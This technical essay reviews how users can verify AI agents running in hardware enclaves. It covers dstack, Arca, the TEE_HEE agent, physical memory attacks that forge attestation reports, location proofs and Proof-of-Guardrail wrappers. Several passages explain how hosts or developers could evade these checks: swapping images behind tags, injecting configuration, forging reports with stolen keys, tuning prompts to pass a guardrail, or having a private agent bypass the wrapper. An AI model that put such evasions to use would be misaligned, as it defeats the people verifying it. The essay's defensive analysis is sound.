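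A *transparency log* is a public list to which its operator can only add entries. The operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes and signs the top hash, so anyone can check that an entry is in the list and that today's list contains all of yesterday's entries. If the depositor's program accepts only images in the log, a developer can't prepare a malicious version just for her without leaving public evidence. The log doesn't check whether code is safe, and it protects her only if someone reads the entries.

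Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI combines a transparency log with a weaker link to the source code. NCC Group's pre-launch review (2025) covered transparency proofs for both the enclave images and the language model's prompts. Publishing prompts this way would suit an agent well, since changing a prompt can matter as much as changing code. But Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the VM images, which made independent review harder. They could confirm that everyone got the same image but would have trouble finding out what it contained.

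### Floating tags and late configuration

Even with a perfect build, the container file may not identify one particular program. Docker lets a developer refer to an image by a tag, such as fund-agent:latest, and the owner of the image registry can attach that tag to a different image at any time. zkSecurity found that dstack measured the file but not the images behind the tags. Someone with access to the registry could replace the agent, wait for the next restart, and get a report identical to the old one.

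The remedy is to name the image by its digest, which changes if the image does. zkSecurity recommended that dstack refuse to start containers without a digest. Phala instead agreed to make digests mandatory in its documentation and official examples, so each verifier must still read the file and look for tags. The depositor should also look for anything the agent downloads after it starts. If a pinned image fetches its prompt from the developer's website every morning, the developer can change the prompt without changing the digest.

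Configuration loaded after the measurement creates a similar problem. The first lesson in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is never to trust data outside the measurement. Meta's system loaded files containing environment variables after the hardware took its measurement, and an attacker could have used them to inject code. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that Meta fixed most of the critical ones before launch.

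dstack has a partial defence. The measured file contains a list of permitted variables, so a host can't introduce new ones. He can change the values of those on the list, however. The developer encrypts the values, but with a public key that the host can obtain from dstack's key service, and zkSecurity found no check on who had done the encrypting. If the list contains only an API key, the host can replace it with a key to an account of his own. If it also contains the web address of the language model, he could presumably direct the agent's questions to a server where he writes the answers himself, and RTMR3 would not change. Phala responded with a security guide and plans for a built-in authentication mechanism. Until an application has one, the list of permitted variables is worth reading as closely as the code.

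### dstack's operating system, key service and gateway

An attestation report can't ensure that the trading agent gets its wallet key back after a restart. Ordinary enclaves encrypt stored data with a key derived from one particular chip. If the server containing that chip breaks or its owner switches it off for good, the money is lost. If the chip turns out to have a flaw, the agent can't move to a safer one.

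dstack therefore separates the keys from the hardware. Its operating system is a small Linux image with little beyond basic utilities, filesystem support and a Docker runtime. After it has measured the container file, it asks a separate key service for the application's secrets. The key service runs in enclaves of its own and holds a root key, from which it derives a different set of keys for each application. It checks the VM's report, compares the container hash with a public registry on a blockchain, and releases the keys only if the registry lists this version. The operating system uses one of them to unlock the encrypted disk.

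Zhou and colleagues built two versions of the key service. In the first, every server has a copy of the root key, so the system keeps working as long as one server does, but an attacker who breaks into one enclave gets the root key and with it the keys of all applications. In the second, the servers hold shares of the root key, and an attacker must compromise a set number of servers to learn anything about it. The second version is the better choice for an agent that holds other people's money.

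The registry also governs updates. Suppose the fund's developers want to release version 2 of the trading agent:

1. They submit its hash to the agent's contract on the blockchain.
2. The people whom the contract names, for instance developers, auditors and representatives of the depositors, approve it with their signatures.
3. When enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list.
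4. The key service starts to release the agent's keys to enclaves that run version 2.

Everyone can see the approvals, which makes this registry a transparency log for one application. But version 2 gets version 1's wallet, so a depositor who audited version 1 also relies on the signers to refuse a bad version 2, or on the developer alone if the contract requires only the developer's signature. She can't detect the update from the application's identifier, because dstack normally derives it from the first container file and keeps it through later updates, so she has to check the hash of the current file each time.

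zkSecurity showed what happens without a registry. The test setup in dstack's instructions started a key service that returned an application's keys whatever the container file contained. A host could add a script that runs with full privileges before the containers start and have it copy out the secrets. The hardware recorded the change correctly in RTMR3, but the key service never looked at the entry. Phala extended its documentation to cover this case.

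The third component, the gateway, serves people who won't run a verification program. It is a proxy in an enclave that checks each application's credentials from the key service and gives the application a web address. It holds the TLS certificates, so a depositor can open the address in a normal browser. She sees the usual padlock but no attestation report and, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, relies on the gateway to do the checking. They restrict which certificate authorities may issue certificates for the address and monitor the public certificate logs for unauthorized ones, but acknowledge that this detects attacks on the domain name system without preventing all of them.

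To trust any application, an outsider therefore has to trust dstack's own parts. The operating system is reproducible. The paper is inconsistent about the key service. One passage describes reproducible builds, but a table lists the service as built inside an enclave. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of dstack on Flashbots' forum, also lists it as built inside an enclave. This affects whether a sceptic can rebuild the service to check it or has to accept a hardware signature.

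The zkSecurity audit, which two consultants carried out over about three weeks in 2025, is the best independent evidence on the system. Its most serious finding was that dstack had built its firmware in a configuration meant for trusted hosts. An image built that way would have passed every measurement check, because its hash was the published one. The production image also contained a tool that lets a host run commands in a VM, though the host would have needed another weakness to start it unnoticed. Phala fixed both problems. The audit left the key service largely unexamined, and zkSecurity recommended auditing it separately. This seems to me the most important gap, because the key service can decrypt every application's data.

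### Arca and Confidential Containers

Dstack and Confidential Containers, an open-source project for cloud platforms, both put the containers and the software that runs them in one enclave. *Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead puts an enclave inside each container. The host controls the software that starts and stops containers, but the depositor doesn't have to trust that software because it stays outside the enclaves.

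Arca also does without an event log for the container. A verifier sends a random number *n*, and the enclave requests a report whose program data is

*d* = Hash(*n* || *pk* || *img*),

where *pk* is the enclave's public key and *img* is the hash of the container image. On SGX, a helper enclave in the same system passes the request on and returns the answer. The verifier accepts if the signature is valid, *d* matches, and the measurement is on her list. A single comparison covers freshness, the key for the connection and the container's identity, which is simpler than replaying ten events.

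But the program supplies *img*, so the value can be trusted only as far as the measured code that computes it. On SGX, the hardware measures the enclave's code directly. On TDX and AMD's SEV, Arca starts a small virtual machine with firmware, a kernel and a temporary filesystem, which for longer tasks loads a larger, usually encrypted filesystem containing the actual program. This leaves the same gap as in dstack, and *img* closes it only if the measured code hashes what it loads. In the AMD version, Lu and colleagues describe the image hash as optional and define it as the hash of the VM's launch image, which would not identify a program loaded later.

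Their main argument against Confidential Containers is its size. A guest operating system, a container runtime and supporting services all run inside the enclave, and a flaw in any of them can expose the agent. Several containers may share the enclave, so an attacker who breaks out of one can reach the others. Arca gives each container its own enclave, which would protect a trading agent, for example, from a compromised web scraper running beside it.

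I find the argument about neighbours convincing, but the one about size only partly so. Lu and colleagues label Arca's trusted computing base "application-level only", yet their TDX and AMD versions include firmware and a guest kernel. Those versions remove only the container runtime from the trusted base. Lu and colleagues are also describing a competitor when they assess Confidential Containers, although they built Arca's SGX version on that project's code. They tested the AMD version on an EPYC 7401, which predates SEV-SNP, so the results are weak evidence for AMD's current enclaves.

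Arca's threat model assumes a remote attacker who has taken over the host's operating system but has no physical access to the machine. That may satisfy a cloud customer who worries about hackers, but it is narrower than an agent's depositor would want, because the depositor worries about the server's owner, who can physically access the machine.

### The TEE_HEE agent

TEE_HEE shows how much of this chain a small team could complete. The agent ran in a dstack VM on Intel TDX and posted every 30 minutes. According to Phala's timeline, it started at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October 2024, its makers announced it 55 minutes later, and they published the code at 7:19 p.m.

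The hardest part was showing that no human still had the password to the program's X account. The makers first gave the program the login for an email account at Cock.li, which they chose because it allows accounts with no recovery option. The program opened a browser inside the enclave, confirmed that the account had no recovery option and changed the email password. It then logged in to X, changed the password, moved the account to that email address, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions. It requested the signed report with the account's name only after completing these steps. Nous Research could therefore argue from the published code that a report with that name existed only if the takeover had succeeded.

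An outsider could check that the report carried Intel's signature and that replaying the event log produced the value in RTMR3. The container file named the image by its digest, 50c3f8a0…5116eb7, so nobody could substitute a different image under the same tag. The file had to stay private because it also contained API keys, so Phala's article links to a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the measured hash named this image.

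The step from the image to the source code was weaker. Phala wrote at the time that the operating system image was not yet fully reproducible, and it encouraged developers to make their container images reproducible in future. Outsiders could download both images and search them for backdoors, but they couldn't rebuild them and compare hashes. An auditor would also have needed the exact source code from launch day, because the repository kept changing. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, records a change on 7 November.

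In the report that Phala printed, RTMR1 and RTMR2 are all zeros, which means that no software had extended them, although Phala describes RTMR0 to RTMR2 as the evidence for the kernel and the first filesystem. MRTD may still have covered the kernel, since Nous Research describes it as a hash of the entire VM image. But the printout includes neither MRTD nor an explanation for the zeros. RTMR3 can't replace the missing evidence, because its value is reliable only if the operating system that writes it is honest.

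Phala also overstated what the attestation report proved. Thirty-four minutes after the announcement, someone created a cryptocurrency called $TEE. Phala wrote that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. The agent's code could show that the program itself didn't issue or trade the token, but no enclave measurement could show whether the agent's makers or their friends had bought some from an ordinary wallet.

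The makers also limited the agent's independence to seven days after launch. The program was then to print the account's credentials to its debug log, so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it to another agent. The signed report from 29 October would still verify, but anyone relying on it in mid-November would have had to read the source code to learn that a person could have written that month's posts by then.

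## Proving where the machine is

TEE_HEE's attestation report came from a genuine Intel processor, but an outsider could not tell from the report whether that processor was in a locked data centre or under somebody's desk. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that standard reports from Intel and AMD servers contain no evidence of where the processor is installed.

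The machine's location matters because enclaves do not protect against every physical attack. Intel and AMD encrypt an enclave's memory, so a thief who removes a memory module cannot read the data on it. But neither company's guarantees cover attackers who tamper with a running machine. Both companies assume that the server is in a guarded building whose owner does not want to attack it.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains why this assumption works for an ordinary cloud customer but not for the users of many agents. (Flashbots is a research company that runs trading infrastructure in enclaves.) A firm that rents a confidential VM from Google has a contract it can enforce in court, but a depositor in the trading fund has no contract with the server's owner. The person who deployed the agent, the person who administers the server and the company that owns it may be strangers to one another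 with competing interests.

### Three attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, two research groups demonstrated three low-cost attacks that exploit physical access to a machine. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap came first, on 30 September. It uses second-hand electronics that cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM, says that their equipment costs less than 50 euros and that limited access to the motherboard is enough. Both attacks need a server with DDR4 memory, an older type. A month after WireTap, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the approach to DDR5, which the latest servers use, again for under $1,000. An earlier estimate for such equipment was around $170,000.

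| Attack | Platforms affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The key that signs a machine's SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including the ability to corrupt it or restore old contents |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | On Intel, the key with which a machine certifies its report-signing keys; on AMD, signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM |

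The newest attack, TEE.fail, concerns Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). A survey by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail (*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*). A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says TEE.fail takes three minutes. The difference hardly matters for an agent's host, who has plenty of time. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the host has.

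### What a host can do with one stolen key

An attacker who extracts the key that Intel has certified for one machine can create new report-signing keys and use them on any computer, including one without an enclave. The attacker can then put anything in a report, and its signatures will still trace back to Intel.

Chuang and colleagues forged attestation reports with a key from a machine that Intel's verification service rated as fully up to date. According to the Ritual survey, one of the forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

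Nearly every check the depositor makes then becomes worthless. The host copies the honest agent's measurement from its public page into a forged report. He also adds her random number and the secret value of her connection, so the defences against old and relayed reports don't help. He has to open only one server, which can stay in his basement while he forges reports for a hundred machines in other countries.

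The forged reports also worked against real software. The WireTap team used one to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data private, and received the secret seed that its nodes share. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside enclaves, could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. According to the survey, the BuilderNet instance was not in production. A trading agent's depositors would face the same danger.

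They also broke the guarantees of every application that relies on dstack. A forger could presumably get an agent's wallet key from dstack's key service.

The researchers also defeated GPU attestation, without breaking Nvidia's chip. They took a valid Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. This let them run two dstack applications, one of them a front end for a language model, with no enclave protection while still passing the Nvidia check. If the CPU report is forged, there may be no measured code to check the GPU, so a genuine GPU report can describe a card that the agent isn't using.

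Protecting the attestation keys better would not be enough to solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues also extracted a private key from a Secret node's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without touching the machine's attestation keys. A host could in principle try to steal an agent's wallet key or its customers' files in the same way.

### Who should have prevented this

Intel and AMD said that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD planned no firmware update, and Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors through an update.

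Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Both vendors leave physical security to the data centre's operator in papers that Chuang and colleagues cite, which supports the vendors' account of what they sold. But many products built on these chips are sold with the promise that customers don't have to trust the operator, and Schneier's objection is hard to answer for those products.

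The weakness comes from a design decision in server chips. Sakurai explains that, under the same key, they encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted these attacks, but they protected far less memory. Chuang and colleagues report that the protected memory grew from 512 megabytes to a terabyte with the newer design. Intel has discontinued the older design, partly for performance reasons, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

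Such attacks continued in 2026 with DDRop, by De Meulemeester and colleagues. In practice, networks have responded by restricting who may take part. WireTap's discoverers recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines based on an attestation report. The Ritual survey found that every network that published a response either already had such restrictions or added them. An agent's users can similarly demand evidence that the server belongs to a data-centre operator they trust.

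### Data Center Execution Assurance

Rezabek and colleagues' protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), adds evidence of where the machine is to an ordinary attestation. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the server's motherboard. The TPM records hashes of the software that starts on the machine and can sign them in a statement called a quote. If the data centre's operator certifies the chip's key, a quote is evidence that the operator owns the machine.

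A host who must supply both an enclave report and a TPM quote can still lie about where the agent runs. He could run it on machine A in his basement and rent machine B in a data centre. When the depositor requests evidence, he sends the enclave report from A and the TPM quote from B. Both are genuine, but together they make it look as if the agent runs in the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues call this a "mix-and-match" attack.

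DCEA covers two settings. In the easier one, a cloud company runs the server's software and gives each customer's VM a virtual TPM, which is a program that does the chip's job. In the harder one, the host rents a whole server and installs his own software beneath the agent's VM. The protocol then goes like this:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. It records the hashes in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
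2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers hold approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the corresponding public key, and the data centre's operator has certified the physical TPM.
3. The agent's VM puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key into its own attestation report.
4. The depositor's program sends a random number and receives the VM's report and the virtual TPM's quote. It checks the certificates of Intel and the operator, the random number in both documents, and whether the key named in the report signed the quote. Finally it compares the measurements.

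The comparison is possible because both sides record how the VM started. For instance, the operating system's kernel appears in RTMR1 on the Intel side and in registers 2 to 5 of the virtual TPM. The operator's certificate and a hardware identifier from Intel identify the machine, since a match alone can't distinguish two servers with the same software.

In the mix-and-match attack, A's report contains the key of A's virtual TPM, but a key on B signed the quote, so the depositor's program detects the mismatch. The host might then change the software on B so that its virtual TPM serves the VM in his basement. But that would change the values in registers 17 and 18, and the signing key on B would stop working. The depositor therefore needs a list of approved host software as well as the agent's measurement. Rezabek and colleagues say the hypervisor and firmware should be open source so that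 others can inspect them.

#### What the security proof covers

Rezabek and colleagues compare DCEA, running on ordinary enclaves, with an ideal enclave that can truthfully attest that it is in the cloud. They prove that no outside observer can tell the two apart, even if an attacker controls all the host's software. The proof uses universal composability, a framework in which a guarantee continues to hold when the protocol runs alongside others.

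They assume that the attacker has no physical access and can't forge hardware signatures, and that the operator certifies only chips in its own buildings. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a host who already has a stolen Intel key. He could rent B, run an honest copy of the agent there and collect a genuine quote. He could then forge a report for his basement machine that names the virtual TPM's key on B and copies the matching measurements, so that the report and the quote agree.

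An additional check against the operator's inventory should catch him. His forged report comes with Intel's certificate for the machine whose key he stole, and that certificate contains the machine's hardware identifier. If the verifier looks up the identifier, the basement machine won't be in the inventory. Rezabek and colleagues mention the identifier, but their list of the verifier's steps doesn't include this lookup. Anyone who adopts DCEA because of TEE.fail should add it.

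When the cloud company runs everything, the guarantee is weaker for another reason. The company controls both the virtual TPM and the certificates, so the link between them depends on the company acting honestly. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider that physically attacked its own customers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a trading agent with a few million dollars, but it is an economic argument rather than a mathematical one.

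#### Prototype and timings

Rezabek and colleagues built the prototype on Google Cloud. Of the five providers they compared, it was the only one that fully supported TDX and TPMs in both settings. They ran each operation 500 times and reported approximate averages:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Quote from a virtual TPM | 0.3 s |
| Quote from a physical TPM | 0.55 s |
| TDX report in a Google VM | 0.05 s |
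| TDX report on a local server without a cloud provider's software | 1.1 s |
| Comparison of measurements | 0.2 s |

They give a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the Google VM. With the local server's figure, the total is 1.6 seconds, although the report and the quote can run in parallel. The comparison time is also approximate, because they timed a similar task on the TPM's log. Even the slower total is small next to the time a language model needs to reason about a trade. The evidence also covers more than one answer if the connection stays open.

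Finding suitable machines is harder. AMD's SEV-SNP has no registers that software can extend after launch, so the comparison doesn't work there in its present form. Operators also have to certify their TPMs and give customers access to them. Flashbots expects some operators to be reluctant, because this creates work and reveals internal details.

### Registries and ownership endorsements

A simpler approach is to ask the operator whether it owns the processor. Google now offers a public registry for this. Intel's certificate for a TDX machine contains a Platform Provisioning ID, which identifies the machine, and the verifier looks up this ID in Google's registry with a single web request. Flashbots has already built this check into its verification software.

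The registry fills a gap that the Ritual survey had described a little earlier. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so someone could run the same firmware in a basement and get a report indistinguishable from one made at Google. With the registry, a verifier can tell from the machine's identifier that it isn't Google's. The check works only for Google, so it doesn't help a depositor whose agent runs at a smaller company.

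#### Can a host copy the identifier?

Anyone who has received a report from a Google machine can read the identifier in it, so a host might copy that identifier into his own evidence. Copying it would work if the identifier were just text that the host supplied.

But Intel signs the identifier together with the machine's public key. If the host attaches the Google machine's certificate to a report from his basement, the report's signature doesn't match the certificate, because he lacks the Google machine's private key. If he signs a report with a key extracted from his own server, he has to attach that server's certificate, and its identifier isn't in the registry. He could also forward an entire report from a Google machine he rents. The identifier would then be correct, and the depositor could detect the relay only through the link between the report and her connection.

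The check fails if someone extracts the key of a machine that really is on the list. Guards and locked doors make it hard to do this with an interposer, but they don't stop a software attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips that extracts the secret behind their attestation keys. If a customer who rents a whole Milan server could carry out this attack, they might obtain the secret of a machine that its operator truthfully lists as its own. Reports forged with that secret would pass any ownership check. A verifier can reduce this risk by rejecting processors with known flaws, wherever they are.

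#### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

Intel has proposed a version of the registry check that any operator could use. In its Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), each processor has a permanent identifier, and each assembled server generates its own when it first starts. The operator records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys. Intel signs a document that links the server's identifier to those of its processors, and the operator then signs a token stating that it owns the server. The verifier compares the server's identifier in the attestation report with the one in the token.

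If the operator sells the server, it performs a factory reset, which gives the server a new identifier that the old token doesn't cover. The operator can also have the old token revoked. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach acknowledge, in a shorter paper also called *Mind the Gap*, that this depends on the operator managing its inventory properly. A dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed server from the building without resetting it. The server's evidence would stay valid until the token expired or the operator updated its records, so an endorsement only shows that a server was in somebody's inventory on a certain date.

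POE also doesn't cover the software beneath the agent's VM. A host could run a modified hypervisor on a properly endorsed server and try to infer secrets from the VM's behaviour. DCEA would detect the change, at least in the setting where it measures the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues, who invented DCEA, suggest using both, with POE to identify the operator's servers and DCEA to check what runs on them. Flashbots expects POE to become the standard for verifying cloud location.

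POE is still mostly a specification. The Ritual survey found that Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and that AMD had announced nothing equivalent. Intel plans to include the endorsement in the attestation report itself later. The survey argues that operators have little reason to build a system around separate tokens before then, since they would have to replace it.

#### The Proof of Cloud alliance

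Smaller data centres could wait years for all of this, so several projects that depend on enclaves have set up a registry of their own. Secret, Nillion, NEAR and Oasis announced the effort in response to TEE.fail, and Phala is also among its backers. The Proof of Cloud alliance plans three levels of evidence:

- At level 1, human witnesses confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control.
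- Level 2 adds cryptographic evidence from a TPM, along the lines of DCEA.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring.

Only level 1 was running at the time of the Ritual survey. At this level, the depositor doesn't have to rely solely on the operator's signature, and the operator doesn't have to support new technology. But the witnesses have to verify every processor individually, which won't scale to a large fleet, and level 1 wouldn't reveal if someone moved the server between their visits. The alliance's charter describes a public, append-only log, but outsiders could not yet query it. Until they can, they have to take the alliance's word for who confirmed what.

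Some cloud customers already get an operator's endorsement by default. Amazon signs every attestation from its Nitro Enclaves, and Microsoft certifies the virtual TPMs on Azure. On Azure, however, the first measurement in the TDX report covers a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's VM. The customer's own measurements come through the virtual TPM, which makes the evidence harder to check.

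#### If the operator is trusted anyway

In reply to a reader, the survey's writer said that current enclaves fail when an attacker has the physical machine, and that a large operator's endorsement is evidence that the attacker doesn't have it. This claim is narrower than the one the reader had asked about, that enclaves don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

The reply is convincing up to a point. An enclave in a known data centre still protects the agent from the person who deployed it and from most of the operator's staff. To attach an interposer there, someone has to smuggle in equipment, get past guards and biometric locks, and come back for the data, which probably takes several people and leaves traces. But the depositor now has to trust the operator, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary, and she should at least know which company it is.

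### Operator, building and country

Google's registry shows the depositor that Google owns the machine, but not which of Google's many data centres it is in. She may need to know that if a contract or a law requires her data to stay in Germany. An ownership token has the same limit unless the operator includes a location in it.

Certificates for virtual TPMs can be more specific, and Rezabek and colleagues note that they often contain the cloud region and the availability zone, a subdivision of a region. This normally identifies the country but may not identify a single building. The agent's developer may not want to reveal that much, so Rezabek and colleagues suggest having the VM check the certificate and release only the result. The operator states the location and signs the certificate, so the certificate is little help to a verifier who doubts that the operator keeps its German customers'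 data in Germany.

Physical measurements would give independent evidence of a machine's location. If a machine answers a fresh random number within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. But networks add delays unrelated to distance, so a slow answer could come from a nearby machine or a distant one. Satellite positioning is more precise but needs a receiver that few servers have.

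*V-PEA* (Krishnan, 2026) proposes a format that combines a machine's position with evidence about the machine. A satellite receiver or a mobile-network modem supplies the position. The server's TPM then signs a single hash that covers the position, its own key, the sensor's identity, a random number, the time, and the program that collected the evidence. Attaching the position to another machine's evidence would invalidate the signature. The server can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates. *V-PEA* is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expires on 15 December 2026 unless renewed.

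The signature protects the position only after the sensor has reported it. Krishnan assumes that some other process, such as a hardware inventory, has established that the sensor is trustworthy. A host who owns the server could feed false satellite signals to the receiver, and the TPM would sign the wrong position. A signed statement from the mobile network helps, but it covers only the location data and doesn't confirm which server the modem is plugged into. When the agent's host is the main suspect, this evidence is weaker than the draft implies when it describes statements as unforgeable. It would suit a company checking that its own servers haven't been moved or misconfigured.

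The country also determines which government can put pressure on the operator. The Ritual survey mentions national security letters, which US authorities use to demand records while forbidding the recipient to disclose the demand. More than 11,000 were issued in 2023. The survey raises the possibility that a government could legally pressure an operator to intercept data around the enclave and a chip maker to hand over keys, though it calls the part about the keys speculative. An order to tamper with a server would also go further than a demand for records.

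If operators in three countries run copies of the same agent on the same inputs, one honest operator is enough to expose a falsified result. With a language model, the copies would also have to produce the same output from the same prompt, which takes extra care. But if each copy holds the customers' files or the wallet key, an attacker needs to break into only one copy to steal them.

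## Trusted shims: small attested programs around a private agent

Measurements, event logs and location checks help the depositor only if she, or an auditor she trusts, can read the agent's source code. Many developers won't publish it, because others could copy a trading strategy or trade against it. The developer can still run the secret program in an enclave and share its measurement, but the depositor then has only the hash of a program she has never seen. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, explains that an agent with private code can prove that something ran correctly, but attestation alone can't convince anyone that the code has a particular property.

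The survey's own remedy is an audit of the private code inside an enclave. A *trusted shim* avoids the need to inspect the agent at all. The developer publishes a small program and keeps the agent to himself. The small program runs in an enclave between the agent and its users, its model or its tools, and the depositor checks the small program's measurement. (Researchers also call such programs wrappers, proxies or gateways.)

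Suppose the fund's shim contains a single rule, that no order may exceed $10,000, and signs every order that passes. The depositor can read the rule and check that each order carries the shim's signature. She still doesn't know why the agent is buying a token, or whether the purchase is a good idea.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for a developer who has a private agent *A* and claims that every reply to a question *x* passes through a public guardrail *g*. The user should therefore receive

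*r* = *g*(*x*, *A*).

The developer might leave *g* out, set it up wrongly or weaken it, and the user would see nothing unusual. An outside auditor could check for this, but Jin and colleagues argue that agents working across many platforms have no auditor everyone trusts.

They put the guardrail into a public wrapper program, *f*, and load the agent into the wrapper afterwards. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, *f* is a complete enclave image with a minimal Linux kernel, Node.js, Python, other libraries and a startup script. The system works like this:

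1. The hardware measures the image, which includes the guardrail and its settings.
2. The startup script isolates the enclave's network and starts a local model server and an attestation server.
3. The wrapper takes in the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
4. The agent sends its requests to the local model server, the only model that its configuration offers. This server is a proxy. It passes requests to GPT-5.1, an outside model, and applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
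5. The attestation server puts a hash of the answer in a report, which the hardware signs. The full design produces a new report for every question.

The agent can stay secret because of where the model proxy sits. Whatever its private instructions, the agent needs the model to write its answers, and every answer from the model goes through the guardrail. The proxy holds each answer until the guardrail has finished, so users don't see the text appear word by word. Jin and colleagues note that guardrails for streamed text exist and would fit the same design.

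#### A proof in a Telegram chat

In a demonstration on Telegram, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token and requests a proof of the answer. The agent advises against it and adds "tee_verified: true". That line is not proof by itself, since a language model can write it without any enclave. For evidence, the user can request the signed document with a special command. The proxy attaches the document directly, so the model cannot invent one.

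The report in this demonstration covers the answer but not the question, so a developer could take a signed "Yes, that's safe" from one conversation and present it in another. The agent also writes its answer twice, once for the attestation server and once for the chat, and the two can differ. In Jin and colleagues' printed example, the chat contains "You should not put the entire $20,000", while the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole". A user who hashed the answer on her screen would presumably get a mismatch, although the printed example may be abridged.

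#### Tests, delays and costs

The checks caught every attempt in Jin and colleagues' tampering tests, but all the attempts came from outside the running program. The tests did not include an attack on the wrapper from within by the private agent, which a malicious developer would probably try.

Jin and colleagues used two guardrails for the timings. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They tested it on examples from ToxicChat, a dataset of toxic and harmless conversations. Loki is a program that picks out the factual claims in an answer and searches the web for evidence. They tested it on FacTool-KBQA, a set of factual questions.

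| Task | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check, ToxicChat | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| Writing the response, ToxicChat | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check, FacTool-KBQA | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
| Writing the response, FacTool-KBQA | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues give an average increase of 34%. That figure matches the two ToxicChat rows, but all four rows average about 30%. The timings vary a lot (2,828 ms has a spread of ±1,663 ms), so the difference between 30% and 34% means little. Producing a report takes another 98 ms, and checking it takes the user about 5 ms. Loki users wait much longer for the fact check itself than for anything the enclave adds.

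The enclave server costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. That is 18.5 times as much, or about $138 a month instead of $7.50. The difference is mainly due to memory, because a Nitro enclave must hold the whole guardrail runtime in memory, including the kernel. A fund can easily afford this, but a hobbyist with a free chatbot may not want to pay it.

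#### When the guardrail fails

A proof that a guardrail ran is only as useful as the guardrail itself. In the tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of those it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false examples but failed to recognise 39% of the true ones. Jin and colleagues therefore insist that nobody should advertise a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety.

A malicious developer can make these numbers worse. The guardrail has to be public, so he can run his own copy and try thousands of prompts until he finds wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still presents a valid proof. They reply that verifiers should demand a guardrail that counts as best practice, which the research community would establish through shared benchmarks and attempts to break guardrails. They expect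 most users to rely on this judgement instead of assessing guardrails themselves. This would help against careless developers, but a better filter would only delay a malicious one, because he has unlimited attempts and the filter stays the same.

A flaw in the wrapper would be worse, because the proof would then be false. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail, for example by sending the attestation server text that the guardrail never received, and the hardware would sign it. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code. But people use OpenClaw because it runs tools, and a prompt can make it run a script, so the wrapper would have to restrict the tools as well.

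Part of the guardrail also ran outside the enclave. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues called Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, the service that TEE_HEE relied on for its model. The proof shows that the wrapper was built to send the text there and act on the verdict, but not that Llama Guard produced the verdict. The wrapper can check the service's certificate to rule out an impostor. Anyone can read the wrapper's code to see which services it calls, but each verifier has to decide whether to trust them.

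### Enclave proxies since Town Crier

A shim can also sit on the line between an agent and an outside service. Town Crier, from the research initiative IC3, used this arrangement before LLM agents existed. A program on a blockchain can't open a web page, so if it needs a share price, somebody has to deliver the price and might lie about it. *Katal* (2019), a proposed framework for finance, describes how Town Crier gets round this:

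1. A contract on the blockchain asks for some data.
2. A relay on an ordinary server notices the request and passes it to an enclave on the same server.
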